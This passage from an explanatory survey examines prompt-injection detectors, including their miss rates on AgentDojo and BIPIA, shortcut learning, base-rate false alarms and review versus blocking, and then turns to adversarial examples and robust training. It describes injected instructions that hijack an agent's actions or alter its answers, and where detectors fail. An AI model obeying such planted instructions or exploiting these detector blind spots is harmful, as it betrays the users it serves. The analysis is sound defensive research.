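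Liu's explanation fits other detectors less well. Prismor learned from short prompts and still caught 72.2% on AgentDojo. Liu points out that AgentDojo's attacks are blunt commands addressed to the model, much like those in direct injection. That is plausible, but "form" here means the wording of the attack, whereas for PIGuard it meant the surrounding text. Sheltron is harder to explain because its maker says it was trained on agent inputs, yet it caught 95.2% on τ-bench and only 20.1% on AgentDojo. Liu's account is well supported for two detectors, but it remains a reasonable guess for the rest until more developers publish their data.

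### Instructions that most detectors miss

All of AgentDojo's attacks are meant to make the agent take an action, such as sending money. BIPIA's attacks have a wider range of goals. Some give the assistant an unrelated task, as if the newsletter had contained a request for Ines's assistant to write a limerick about violins. Others change the answer to the user's own request, for example by having the summary written in French.

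Requests for unrelated work were the hardest to detect, though PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of them. The original Prompt Guard was next at 39%, and no other approach caught more than 20%. On other attacks, the detectors had different weaknesses. Sheltron caught 87% of the attacks that changed the answer but only 16% of one group involving program code. The Qwen judge caught 61% of that code group but 1% of the attacks that changed the answer.

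The judge's 1% result may be partly due to its instructions. Liu asked it to look for actions and tasks the user had not requested, and to ignore ordinary requests between people. A request for French is arguably neither an action nor a new task. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a judge whose instructions also cover requests for extra work and attempts to take over the format or content of the answer. Liu thinks broader instructions might close the gap but did not measure how many false alarms they would cause.

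Some researchers would not count all of these as failures. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) left out BIPIA's everyday requests, such as recommending a book, on the grounds that a detector is arguably right to pass them. A stray limerick does little harm, but Ines didn't authorise it. An instruction that changes what a summary says could also mislead her, and the application would have no tool call to block.

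### Learning the collection instead of the attack

A classifier can learn any feature that separates the two labels, even one unrelated to prompt injection. In the first version of Szczepaniak and colleagues' collection, the attacks were single sentences with a median length of about 20 words, and the harmless texts were documents of about 120 words. A classifier could label almost all of them correctly from length alone. On Ines's mail, it would probably have flagged the short note about the tenor's cold and passed the newsletter. The researchers noticed the problem and inserted the attacks into documents, so that length no longer separated the two labels.

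Another shortcut appeared even then. After three training passes through the new collection, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 47% of harmless Wikipedia texts and PIGuard flagged 39%. Prompt Guard 2 had flagged none of them after a single pass. Its overall F1 was still slightly higher after three passes (0.941 against 0.934), so a developer choosing between the two versions by F1 would have picked the one that flagged the Wikipedia texts.

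*CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of instructions hidden in PDF files, describes a word-count classifier that scored perfectly on unseen test files. An audit found that some of its heaviest weights were on words from the wrapper and other by-products of how the researchers generated the files. CASCADE's rules had also reacted to a wrapper, but its developers could compare the harmless records with and without one. A shortcut in a learned detector is harder to find because it is somewhere among millions of parameters.

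Testing on held-out texts doesn't solve this if they come from the same source as the training texts. Fomin used eighteen datasets and compared the usual random split with a stricter test, in which the classifier trained on seventeen datasets and scored the texts in the remaining one. The classifiers were linear probes, which classify a text using the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Fomin measured the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. For probes on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC fell from 0.996 with random splits to 0.912 with whole datasets left out. Across the four models tested, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

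A second classifier could tell which dataset a text came from with 96.6% accuracy. Most of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless texts, so recognising the dataset was often enough to classify the text correctly. Fomin does not attribute the whole drop to this. Removing fourteen of the shortcuts identified in the analysis changed the AUC by only a tenth of a point, apparently because other features substituted for them.

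### Detectors and thresholds under changed conditions

The best detector in one setting may be mediocre in another. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained several kinds of detector on the same 694 prompts and tested them on three outside collections. They compared the detectors by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for harmless texts. On a mixture of harmful requests and everyday instructions, a fine-tuned language model scored highest, at about 0.75, while a detector based on simple word counts scored 0.50. On injections mixed with harmless prompts that contained suspicious words, the word-count detector scored highest, at 0.81.

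Akinrele and Gowda then added indicators for typical attack phrases to the word-count model. On the collection with the suspicious-looking harmless prompts, its macro-F1 dropped to 0.62, and its detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 23% to 1%. The added phrases were unreliable signs of an attack there because many harmless texts used similar language. The exact ranking of the detectors matters less than how easily it changed, since the training set was small and the attacks in the first collection were harmful requests, not injections.

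Detection thresholds also transfer poorly to other kinds of input. Biswas set the thresholds of three released detectors, ProtectAI v2 and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2, so that each flagged 1% of harmless prompts in a standard collection of typed prompts. At those thresholds, they missed from 1% to 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack.

On average, the detectors gave the attacks they missed a probability of at least 99% of being harmless, so having a person review borderline scores would catch few of them. In a further experiment, Biswas varied the wording of an instruction separately from its placement, on its own or inside a document. The scores depended mostly on how harmful the wording sounded, so the detectors would probably miss a polite request for a calendar entry.

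## False alarms and the choice of threshold

Liu compared detectors at a false-positive rate of 1%. Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so even at that rate, a detector that catches 69% of attacks can raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

### How many alarms are real

Let p be the share of tool outputs that contain an injection, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. The detector correctly flags a share pd of all outputs and wrongly flags a share (1 − p)f. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are real is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f), which is the detector's precision on that traffic.

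Suppose, for illustration, that an application processes one million tool outputs and 100 of them contain an injection. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4% of AgentDojo's attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. At those rates, it would flag about 69 of the 100 injections and about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless outputs, so only about one alarm in 145 would be real.

A better detection rate would hardly change this. If the detector caught all 100 injections, the share of real alarms would rise from 0.7% to 1.0%. Lowering the false-positive rate has a much larger effect:

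| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 41% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 87% |

The table uses a detection rate of 69.4% throughout, which favors the detector, because a detector catches fewer attacks at a stricter threshold. At that detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to be about 7 in 100,000 for half of the alarms to be real.

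An output that the detector doesn't flag is almost certainly harmless, but that was also true before the scan. Passing the scan lowers the chance that the output contains an injection from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 32,000.

The same problem arose earlier in intrusion detection. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered software that searches a computer system's logs for break-ins. Axelsson assumed a small site with a million log records a day and two attempted break-ins, each affecting ten records. Even if the software flagged all twenty of those records, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would make a third of the alarms false. At 1 in 1,000, only 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected the security officer to have stopped caring about them by then. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a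 Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complained that people in the field still had no clear idea of how low the false-alarm rate must be.

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) raised this concern about prompt injection detection in *PromptShield*, a paper on a learned detector with the same name as the rule library. They doubted that any model provider would want a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use.

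### How often a harmless task stops

The formula for long documents cut into segments also applies to tasks if one flagged output is enough to stop a task. If the false-positive rate per output is f and errors are independent, a harmless task with n outputs is stopped with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 1%, that is about 5% for 5 outputs, 18% for 20 and 63% for 100. To keep that probability below 5% for tasks with 20 outputs, the owner would need a false-positive rate of about 0.26%.

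Independence means that a false alarm on one output doesn't change the chance of a false alarm on the next. Real errors tend to cluster, because a detector gives the same text the same score every time. PIGuard's false alarm on the password confirmation would stop every task in which the agent changes a password, even on a retry, but would not affect users who never change one.

Liu's results allow a rough check of the formula. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, and tasks had 3.5 outputs on average, so the formula predicts that 71% of tasks would be stopped. The measured figure was 60%. Part of the gap arises because tasks vary in length, so the gap does not isolate the effect of clustering. The formula is close enough for planning, but it does not predict which users will be affected.

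### Seven detectors under several conditions

Both formulas need a false-positive rate, which depends on the harmless text the detector reads. Shire and Kim built PIDS-Bench to measure attack detection and the false-positive rate on several kinds of text. They tested seven detectors and trained three of them, a word-count model and two fine-tuned language models (DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3), on 27,093 prompts. ProtectAI v2 and DeBERTa-PI are ready-made injection detectors. Shire and Kim class the other two, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 and Meta's Llama Guard 3-1B, as general safety classifiers. Each detector received one English prompt at a time, without surrounding conversation, and the attacks were fixed.

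The ordinary test is the held-out test that Shire and Kim also used for their rules. Its prompts come from much the same sources as the training data. The 1,472 harmless security-related prompts are about subjects such as system prompts, guardrails and attacks. Shire and Kim selected 872 of them by topic from three public collections of requests and conversations, and wrote the other 600. Two people independently checked whether the prompts in a sample of 200 were harmless, and disagreed about only one.

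Another set contains 405 attacks disguised with look-alike letters, invisible characters or digits in place of letters. The last two conditions move the input away from the training data. One changes the subject to medicine, law, finance or program code. The other changes the format by placing the prompt inside JSON (a data format that many tools return), surrounding it with other text, or adding an official-sounding prefix. A further set is balanced across six types of attack, and the two fine-tuned models caught at least 95% of the attacks of each type.

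The table gives the results at a threshold of 0.5 or at the detector's own default setting. The figures for DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3 are averages over five training runs.

| Detector | F1, ordinary test | Public security-related prompts flagged | Written security-related prompts flagged | Disguised attacks caught | F1, new subjects | Harmless prompts flagged, new formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
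| Word counts | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% | 96.5% | 0.951 | 79.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% | 98.8% | 0.889 | 78.3% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% | 98.7% | 0.960 | 81.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% | 90.6% | 0.910 | 45.2% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% | 97.0% | 0.795 | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% | 32.3% | 0.190 | 33.2% |
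| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% | 48.4% | 0.792 | 22.2% |

DeBERTa-v3 has the best F1 on the ordinary test, 0.988, and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless prompts there. But it flagged 31% of the harmless security-related prompts from public collections. A buyer who saw only the F1 would not know this. The three detectors that Shire and Kim developed had an advantage on the ordinary test because they were trained on similar prompts.

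The two general classifiers raised fewer false alarms than most of the others but missed more than half of the ordinary attacks. ProtectAI v2 flagged the smallest share of the public prompts, but it flagged five times that share of the written ones.

The trained detectors handled disguised attacks well, but their training data contained the same kinds of disguise. On new subjects, they missed attacks and flagged harmless texts. DistilBERT caught only 44% of the attacks phrased in programming terms, compared with nearly all of those in the other three subjects. The word-count model flagged 25% of the harmless legal texts, which came from the European Court of Human Rights, and at most about 1% of the harmless texts on other subjects.

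DeBERTa-v3 flagged 72% of the harmless prompts inside JSON and 92% with the official-sounding prefix, but these prompts came from the security-related set and were already difficult before the format changed. JSON does not always cause false alarms, since several of Liu's detectors flagged none of τ-bench's harmless JSON outputs.

### Why moving the threshold does not help

The natural response to too many false alarms is to raise the threshold. Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 on their three trained detectors, looking for one that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test and flagged at most 10% of the public security-related prompts. No threshold met both conditions for any detector in any training run. With F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest false-positive rates on those prompts averaged 23% for DeBERTa-v3, 24% for the word-count model and 28% for DistilBERT. Shire and Kim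 consider even 10% more than many applications would accept.

This happens because DeBERTa-v3 gives few prompts a score in the middle of the scale. In one training run, it scored 62.8% of the harmless security-related prompts at 0.1 or less and 32.1% at 0.9 or more, with only about 5% in between. A threshold just above 0.1 would flag about 37% of these prompts, and raising it to 0.9 would still flag about 32%. To let the rest through, the owner would have to set the threshold near the top of the scale, where real attacks also score, and would start to miss some of them.

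When scores bunch at the two ends of the range, the choice of threshold also becomes rather arbitrary. Across five training runs of DeBERTa-v3, the threshold with the best F1 on the validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, but the resulting F1 was almost the same.

Shire and Kim also tried recalibration, which adjusts the scores to better match real frequencies. This roughly halved the calibration error, but the number of false alarms at a threshold of 0.5 did not change. Their method also keeps the prompts in the same order, so it cannot move a harmless prompt below attacks that originally scored lower.

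Their result depends on requiring an F1 of 0.95, which is possible only if the detector catches at least 90.5% of the attacks. Choosing DistilBERT's threshold using the labels of the security-related test set reduced false alarms on that set to 5%, and the detector still caught 78.9% of the ordinary attacks. These figures are optimistic because a real owner doesn't have those labels. They show that changing the threshold can reduce false alarms if the owner will accept many more missed attacks.

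Akinrele and Gowda found even worse trade-offs. On their mixture of harmful requests and everyday instructions, one combined detector ranked a random attack above a random harmless prompt 78% of the time. It caught about half of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 10% and none at 1%. They also tested LLM Guard, a ready-made scanner that uses the ProtectAI v2 model. On the collection whose harmless prompts contain suspicious words, it caught no attacks at a false-positive rate of 1% and 0.3% of them at 5%. On a larger collection without those deliberately difficult prompts, LLM Guard caught more attacks at both rates than the detectors they compared it with.

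### What training on difficult examples repaired

The word-count model shows most clearly why harmless prompts score so high, because anyone can read its weights. Words such as "tool", "internal", "disregard", "system" and "instructions" count strongly towards an attack, but they are also common in honest questions about AI. About 39% of the harmless public prompts contain terms for systems, tools or context. A request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking scored 0.85.

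Shire and Kim could not inspect the two fine-tuned models in this way, so they hypothesise that these models rely on similar cues. Some evidence supports this. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 59% of the harmless public prompts that assigned the model a role, set up an imaginary scene or asked it to run something, compared with 25% of the others. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports related shortcuts in other defences, which reacted to particular words, the topic or a text's position in the prompt.

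If a detector has learned to treat mentions of system prompts as attacks, the obvious fix is to train it on harmless examples that mention them. Shire and Kim added 419 such written examples to the training data and retrained both language models.

| Harmless security-related prompts flagged | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, written prompts | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa-v3, public prompts | 31.4% | 31.0% |
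| DistilBERT, written prompts | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT, public prompts | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The false alarms on written prompts almost disappeared, and F1 on the ordinary test stayed the same. On the public prompts, DeBERTa-v3 hardly improved, and DistilBERT's modest improvement varied too much between training runs to be statistically significant. Both models did slightly worse on new subjects.

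More examples of the same kind would probably not have helped, because pools of 100, 200, 300 and 419 examples gave much the same result on the public prompts. The models seem to have learned what Shire and Kim's own harmless prompts look like, much as PIGuard had learned what BIPIA looks like. Shire and Kim did not try adding harmless prompts from the public collections. An owner with a log of real traffic could do the equivalent by training on false alarms from that log, which seems likely to work better than writing examples by hand.

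### From stress tests to live traffic

Shire and Kim chose these prompts for their subject matter, and they warn that the rates measure sensitivity to difficult text and do not predict performance in use. DeBERTa-v3's 31% rate is therefore not an estimate of how much ordinary traffic it would flag.

The overall false-positive rate depends on how much of the traffic is security-related. If a share s of the prompts are security-related and resemble the public ones, and the rest resemble those in the ordinary test, the overall rate is about 31.4% × s + 1.2% × (1 − s). That gives 1.5% when s is 1% and 7.2% when s is 20%. The rate for Ines's choir mail would be near 1.5% or lower, while the rate for a software developers' help desk could be above 7.2%.

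Even the lower figure is a problem when attacks are rare. Shire and Kim calculated DeBERTa-v3's precision from its errors on the ordinary test, which had no difficult prompts. If one prompt in ten is an injection, 89% of its alarms are real, but if one in a thousand is, only 7% are real.

Some detectors do much better on harmless text, as Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender and Prompt Guard 2 did in Liu's tests. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the safety filter LLaDA-Guard raised no false alarms on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that each contain one to three words typical of injections. Another filter, Granite, flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. So a filter can avoid false alarms on suspicious vocabulary. But these are general safety filters, and one that was not designed to detect injections at all would also get a perfect score on NotInject.

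A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise them in use. If the true false-positive rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent harmless texts is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. NotInject has 339 prompts, so no false alarms there is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.9%. For the 1,533 harmless τ-bench outputs, the limit is about 0.2%, which could still mean 2,000 false alarms in a million outputs. To support a claim that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, an owner would need about 30,000 harmless texts with no false alarms. A busy application could collect that many from its own traffic, but someone would have to check that they were harmless.

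### When to flag for review instead of blocking

In the example with a million outputs, blocking every flagged output would stop 69 injections and discard 9,999 harmless outputs, or about 144 for each injection. Blocking is worthwhile only if a successful injection does more than 144 times as much harm as discarding a harmless output. The harm ratio needed is higher if the target model would have ignored some of the injections anyway.

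For Ines, preventing a stray calendar entry is clearly not worth losing 144 batches of mail. If her assistant could pay the choir's bills, she might reasonably accept that loss. The same detector at the same threshold can therefore justify blocking for one tool and only a warning for another.

Sending alarms to a person avoids the lost mail, but a reviewer who spent one minute on each would need about 168 hours to find the 69 real ones, and could not stay attentive that long. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on the permission prompts in Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent. During a session, each of 1,053 paid testers saw one prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

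Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the prompts with an automatic check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The prompts were also requests for permission, not injection alarms. Still, the decline within a session is what Axelsson predicted for security staff.

Akinrele and Gowda discuss passing only the uncertain cases to a person or a more expensive model. This would save time, but it would do little for detectors like DeBERTa-v3, which scored only about 5% of the security-related prompts between 0.1 and 0.9, so a second check has to cover the confident alarms as well.

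Another model can do that checking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that examines the agent's proposed actions, separately from the detector that scans tool outputs. A fast first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions. A slower second stage re-examined the flagged actions and reduced the false alarm rate to 0.4%. With the second stage added, the share of risky actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, in a sample of only 52 risky actions.

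*Parallax* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents. When an injection classifier checked every type of action, the system blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. The classifier caused 14 of these false alarms, scoring the actions as injections with a confidence of 1.00. When the types of action that caused false alarms skipped the classifier and went to a second-stage check, the system blocked none of the 50.

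An alarm can also trigger a milder response than a block. When Claude Code's scanner flags a tool output, it adds a warning to the agent's context and passes the output on. Ines's assistant would still read about the tenor's cold and the rent, along with a caution about following instructions in the mail. This protects her only if the target model acts on the warning. When an action is blocked, Anthropic lets the agent look for another way to do the task and brings in a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, so a single false alarm usually leads to just one retry.

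Review makes most sense when false alarms far outnumber real ones and the agent can wait for an answer before doing anything serious. Blocking is better when the possible damage is severe and nobody is available to look in time. An application could also combine the two by letting the agent read a flagged message but requiring it to ask Ines before it sends mail or money in the same task. Most false alarms would then never reach her, because she usually wants only a summary.

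## Adversarial examples and why there may be nothing to read

An adversarial example need not contain an instruction, unlike the music shop's newsletter, which was hard to flag but did contain one. The changes made to the input are also often too small to notice.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the systematic study of the problem to two groups. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues showed that maliciously altered inputs could get past classifiers, including neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in image classifiers and gave adversarial examples their name.

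### A formal definition

Start with an input x that a model labels correctly. An adversarial example for x is another input x′ that meets three conditions:

d(x, x′) ≤ ε, f(x′) ≠ f(x), and y(x′) = y(x).

Here f is the model, f(x) is the label it gives x, and y(x) is the right label. The function d measures the distance between two inputs, and ε is the largest distance that counts as a small change. So x′ is close to x and has the same right label, but the model labels the two differently.

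The third condition excludes cases where the model is right to change its answer. If somebody retouches a picture of a 3 until it is an 8, a model that answers "8" is correct. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) states only the first two conditions, because a small enough change to an image usually leaves a person's answer the same.

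The definition doesn't require instructions, or even an attacker. An adversarial example could in principle arise by accident, though Brau and colleagues note that random changes rarely produce one unless they are large.

Distance between images is easy to define because a digital image is a list of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, are 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers. Each colour value usually has 256 levels. Researchers rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, so one step of brightness is 1/255.

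Two measures of distance are common. The maximum distance is the largest change to any single value. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets every value in the image change by up to eight steps. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it allows a large change to a few values or a tiny change to all of them.

Text has no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter. The closest measure of a small change is edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, but it is a poor guide to meaning. "The hall is now free" and "The hall is not free" differ by one letter, but a model should treat them differently. "We can't have the hall" and "The hall is unavailable" differ by many letters but mean nearly the same. Keeping the edit distance below a small ε therefore doesn't ensure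 that the right label stays the same, and a large edit distance doesn't mean that it has changed.

### How many small changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks have adversarial examples because they behave too linearly, contrary to the usual guess at the time that strong non-linearity was the cause. They started with a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs as a word-count detector does.

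Suppose the model has n inputs, its weights have an average absolute value of m, and no input may change by more than ε. Changing an input moves the score by the change times that input's weight. If all the changes push the score in the same direction, they can move it by up to ε × m × n. With 1,000 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and changes of at most 0.01, the score can move by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0.

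Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, because about half of them push the score up and the rest push it down. If the weights are all about the same size, the score typically moves by ε × m × √n, or about 0.03. The aligned changes move it about 32 times as far, though each one is no larger.

A movement of 1.0 can easily change the label. With the formula that word-count detectors use, moving the total from −0.5 to +0.5 raises the score from 0.38 to 0.62. At a threshold of 0.5, the aligned changes flip the label, while a random movement of 0.03 would leave the score at about 0.38.

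Aligned changes move the score √n times as far as random ones, where n is the number of input values. This ratio is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 388 for an image with 150,528 values, a common size for larger photographs. The maximum distance stays the same however many values change, so a picture can look untouched and still produce a very different score.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier on handwritten 3s and 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The change was visible, but people can still read the digits easily. For GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, a change the size of the smallest step in an ordinary image file altered the label of a photograph.

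They also found that training on random noise did little to protect networks against aligned changes. Networks trained on noisy digits still misclassified between 86% and 90% of adversarial digits, about as many as a network without such training. This is expected from the arithmetic, since noise that cancels out hardly changes the score.

### Objections to the linear account

The calculation is exact for a linear model, but deep networks are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear, because designers make training easier by choosing components that behave almost linearly.

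*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests that assumption directly. The tested networks divide the input space into regions and behave linearly within each one. If the linear account is right, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the network was much less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one.

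This result is strong evidence against the idea that each image sits in one large linear region. It does less to undermine the broader point that small effects add up, because a score can keep rising as the input moves from one region to the next, even if the rate changes.

Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation instead. They estimated how many independent directions an image can vary in while a network remains more than 90% confident of its class. By one measure, the number for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was about 3,060 of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of a class varied in only about 10. The images that the network confidently labels "cat", which include some that look like noise to a person, therefore spread through nearly the whole space, and some are bound to lie close to any given picture of a dog.

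In a simplified model, they calculated how far a random image is from such a set. The average squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 as the set went from few dimensions to all 3,072. They then compared 18 real networks and found that those whose classes had fewer dimensions tended to be more robust. The comparison fits their explanation, but it doesn't show that reducing the dimensions would make a network robust, since training might change both.

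Researchers have not settled the cause. But both explanations are about weights and distances, and in neither does it matter what the input says.

### Road signs, recordings and spam

The best-known cases come from computer vision. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. They also mention systems in high-security settings that misidentified people wearing glasses.

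None of these inputs contains an instruction planted for a model. The glasses and the road have no text to scan. The stop sign has a word on it, but the road authority put it there for drivers, and a model that read it correctly would have avoided the error. A scanner that extracted every word from the image would return "STOP", which contains nothing to flag.

Brau and colleagues note that adversarial changes to audio can be inaudible through a loudspeaker and still alter a model's output, citing work by Carlini and Wagner on speech-to-text systems. For example, a choir member might leave Ines a message that rehearsal starts at seven, and an attacker might alter the recording so that people still hear "seven" but the transcript says "eleven". Neither version contains an instruction to a model, so a scanner checking the transcript would find only an ordinary sentence about a rehearsal. It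 would have something to detect only if the attacker could make the false transcript an instruction.

Spam filtering is closer to the mail that Ines's assistant reads. In a case study in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), researchers turned Pythia language models into spam classifiers and measured how often automated attacks made them give the wrong answer. Such a classifier can only label a message as spam or not spam. It has no tools and cannot carry out an instruction, so an attacker has no use for one. The attack only has to move the classifier's score across the threshold between the two labels.

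If an attack of this kind worked on Ines's spam filter, the filter might mistakenly let an advertisement for cheap violins into her inbox. Her assistant's injection scanner could well inspect that message when the assistant later searches her mail. The scanner would be right to pass it, because the advertisement is meant to sell violins to people and contains no instructions for the assistant.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) names malware classification as another use in which such errors could have severe consequences. A malicious program consists of instructions for a processor, which a scanner that looks for requests to a language model would not recognise.

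Most of these systems also have no injection scanner. A vehicle's camera sends arrays of numbers to a vision model, and a spam filter normally runs on the mail server before any assistant opens the message. Injection scanners are used in applications that build prompts for language models, and even there some, like OpenRouter's, skip images and audio.

The main reference works treat the two threats separately. Vassilev and colleagues list evasion, their term for attacks with adversarial examples, under predictive AI, and prompt injection under generative AI. OWASP lists evasion and prompt injection as separate input threats and refers to a separate input-handling control for each. An altered stop sign is clearly a case of evasion, but the boundary is less clear when an attacker uses a computer to search for text that steers a language model.

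### Training on adversarial examples

Since the weakness is in how a model turns inputs into outputs, the main defences change the model. The most widely used is adversarial training, in which the model trains on altered inputs together with their right labels. In mathematical form, the aim is to find the parameters θ that minimise

E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here δ is the change to the input, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The expression in brackets is the largest penalty any allowed change could cause, and E averages it over the training examples. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) describes the same approach for models that combine images and text.

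In early work, Goodfellow and colleagues used training to cut a network's error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its error rate on ordinary digits also fell slightly. But when the trained network got an adversarial digit wrong, it was still 81.4% confident on average.

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, because the training program can't try every allowed change. It uses the worst change it finds, and a better search might find a worse one. Tests have the same limitation. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly under every allowed change, but researchers can only measure the share it labels correctly under the attacks they try. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the measured figure is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

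Measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used in the test. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that networks trained with one method had a robust accuracy of 51.31% on CIFAR-10 under a common attack and 42.43% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Networks trained against a single fast attack correctly labelled 84.89% of ordinary images but none under AutoAttack, a failure that testing on ordinary images alone would have missed.

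The spam classifiers had a similar problem. The researchers wanted to cut the success rate of a strong attack to 10% while losing no more than two percentage points of ordinary accuracy. No model of any size reached that target after training on a weaker attack.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as a common test for every model. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when AutoAttack's creators retested more than 50 defended models, they found that earlier tests had often overstated robustness by more than ten percentage points.

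*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 models on the leaderboard with ordinary models, which had no adversarial training. The table shows the most robust model in each category. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Test | Largest change allowed | Robust model, ordinary images | Robust model, under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, ordinary images |
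|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

All four robust models date from 2024, as does the newest entry Bunzel found on the leaderboard in July 2026. Better models may exist that nobody has submitted. But in October 2026, Brau and colleagues also cited a 2024 model as the best on CIFAR-10. They give its robust accuracy as 74%, slightly below the figure in Bunzel's list.

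These are large improvements on having no defence. Salvatore and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that labelled 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and 0% under attack. But the most robust ImageNet model fails on more than a third of images when the attacker can change each pixel value by only four brightness levels.

Robust models make more errors on unaltered images than ordinary models do. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary model mislabels 0.5% of unaltered images and the most robust model mislabels 6.4%, nearly thirteen times as many. On ImageNet, the error rate rises from 9% to 21.2%. These extra errors affect ordinary use, because the great majority of inputs are unaltered.

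Part of the gap exists because the best ordinary models also have better designs. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary models of exactly the same design, the robust models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the test. This is a fairer estimate of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, although it still relies on published accuracies from different training runs.

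Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. Training the 2024 model that Brau and colleagues cite took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its developers estimated that the method would level off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, and that reaching it would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. More efficient methods could change that estimate, but using larger computers alone looks like a poor way to close the gap.

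Robustness to one kind of change may not extend to others. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. When the researchers counted each model's worst result, robustness fell below random guessing.

### Guarantees within a fixed distance

Certified robustness uses a proof instead of a search for attacks. For a given input, a program calculates a distance, called a certificate, within which no change to the input can alter the model's label.

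The most direct approach is to check a network exhaustively, either finding a change to the input that alters the label or proving that none exists. This problem is NP-complete for common types of network, and Brau and colleagues consider exhaustive checking too slow for real-time use on networks of a useful size.

A faster approach limits how sensitive the network can be. If a network has a Lipschitz constant of L, a change of size r in its input can change its vector of output scores by at most L × r. Suppose the winning class has the score s₁ and the runner-up has s₂. With Euclidean distance, the label cannot change within

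(s₁ − s₂) / (L√2).

The √2 is there because a change can lower the winner's score and raise the runner-up's at the same time. If L is 1 and the two scores are 0.9 and 0.5, the certificate is 0.4/√2, or about 0.28. The calculation uses only scores the model already produces, so it adds almost no computing time.

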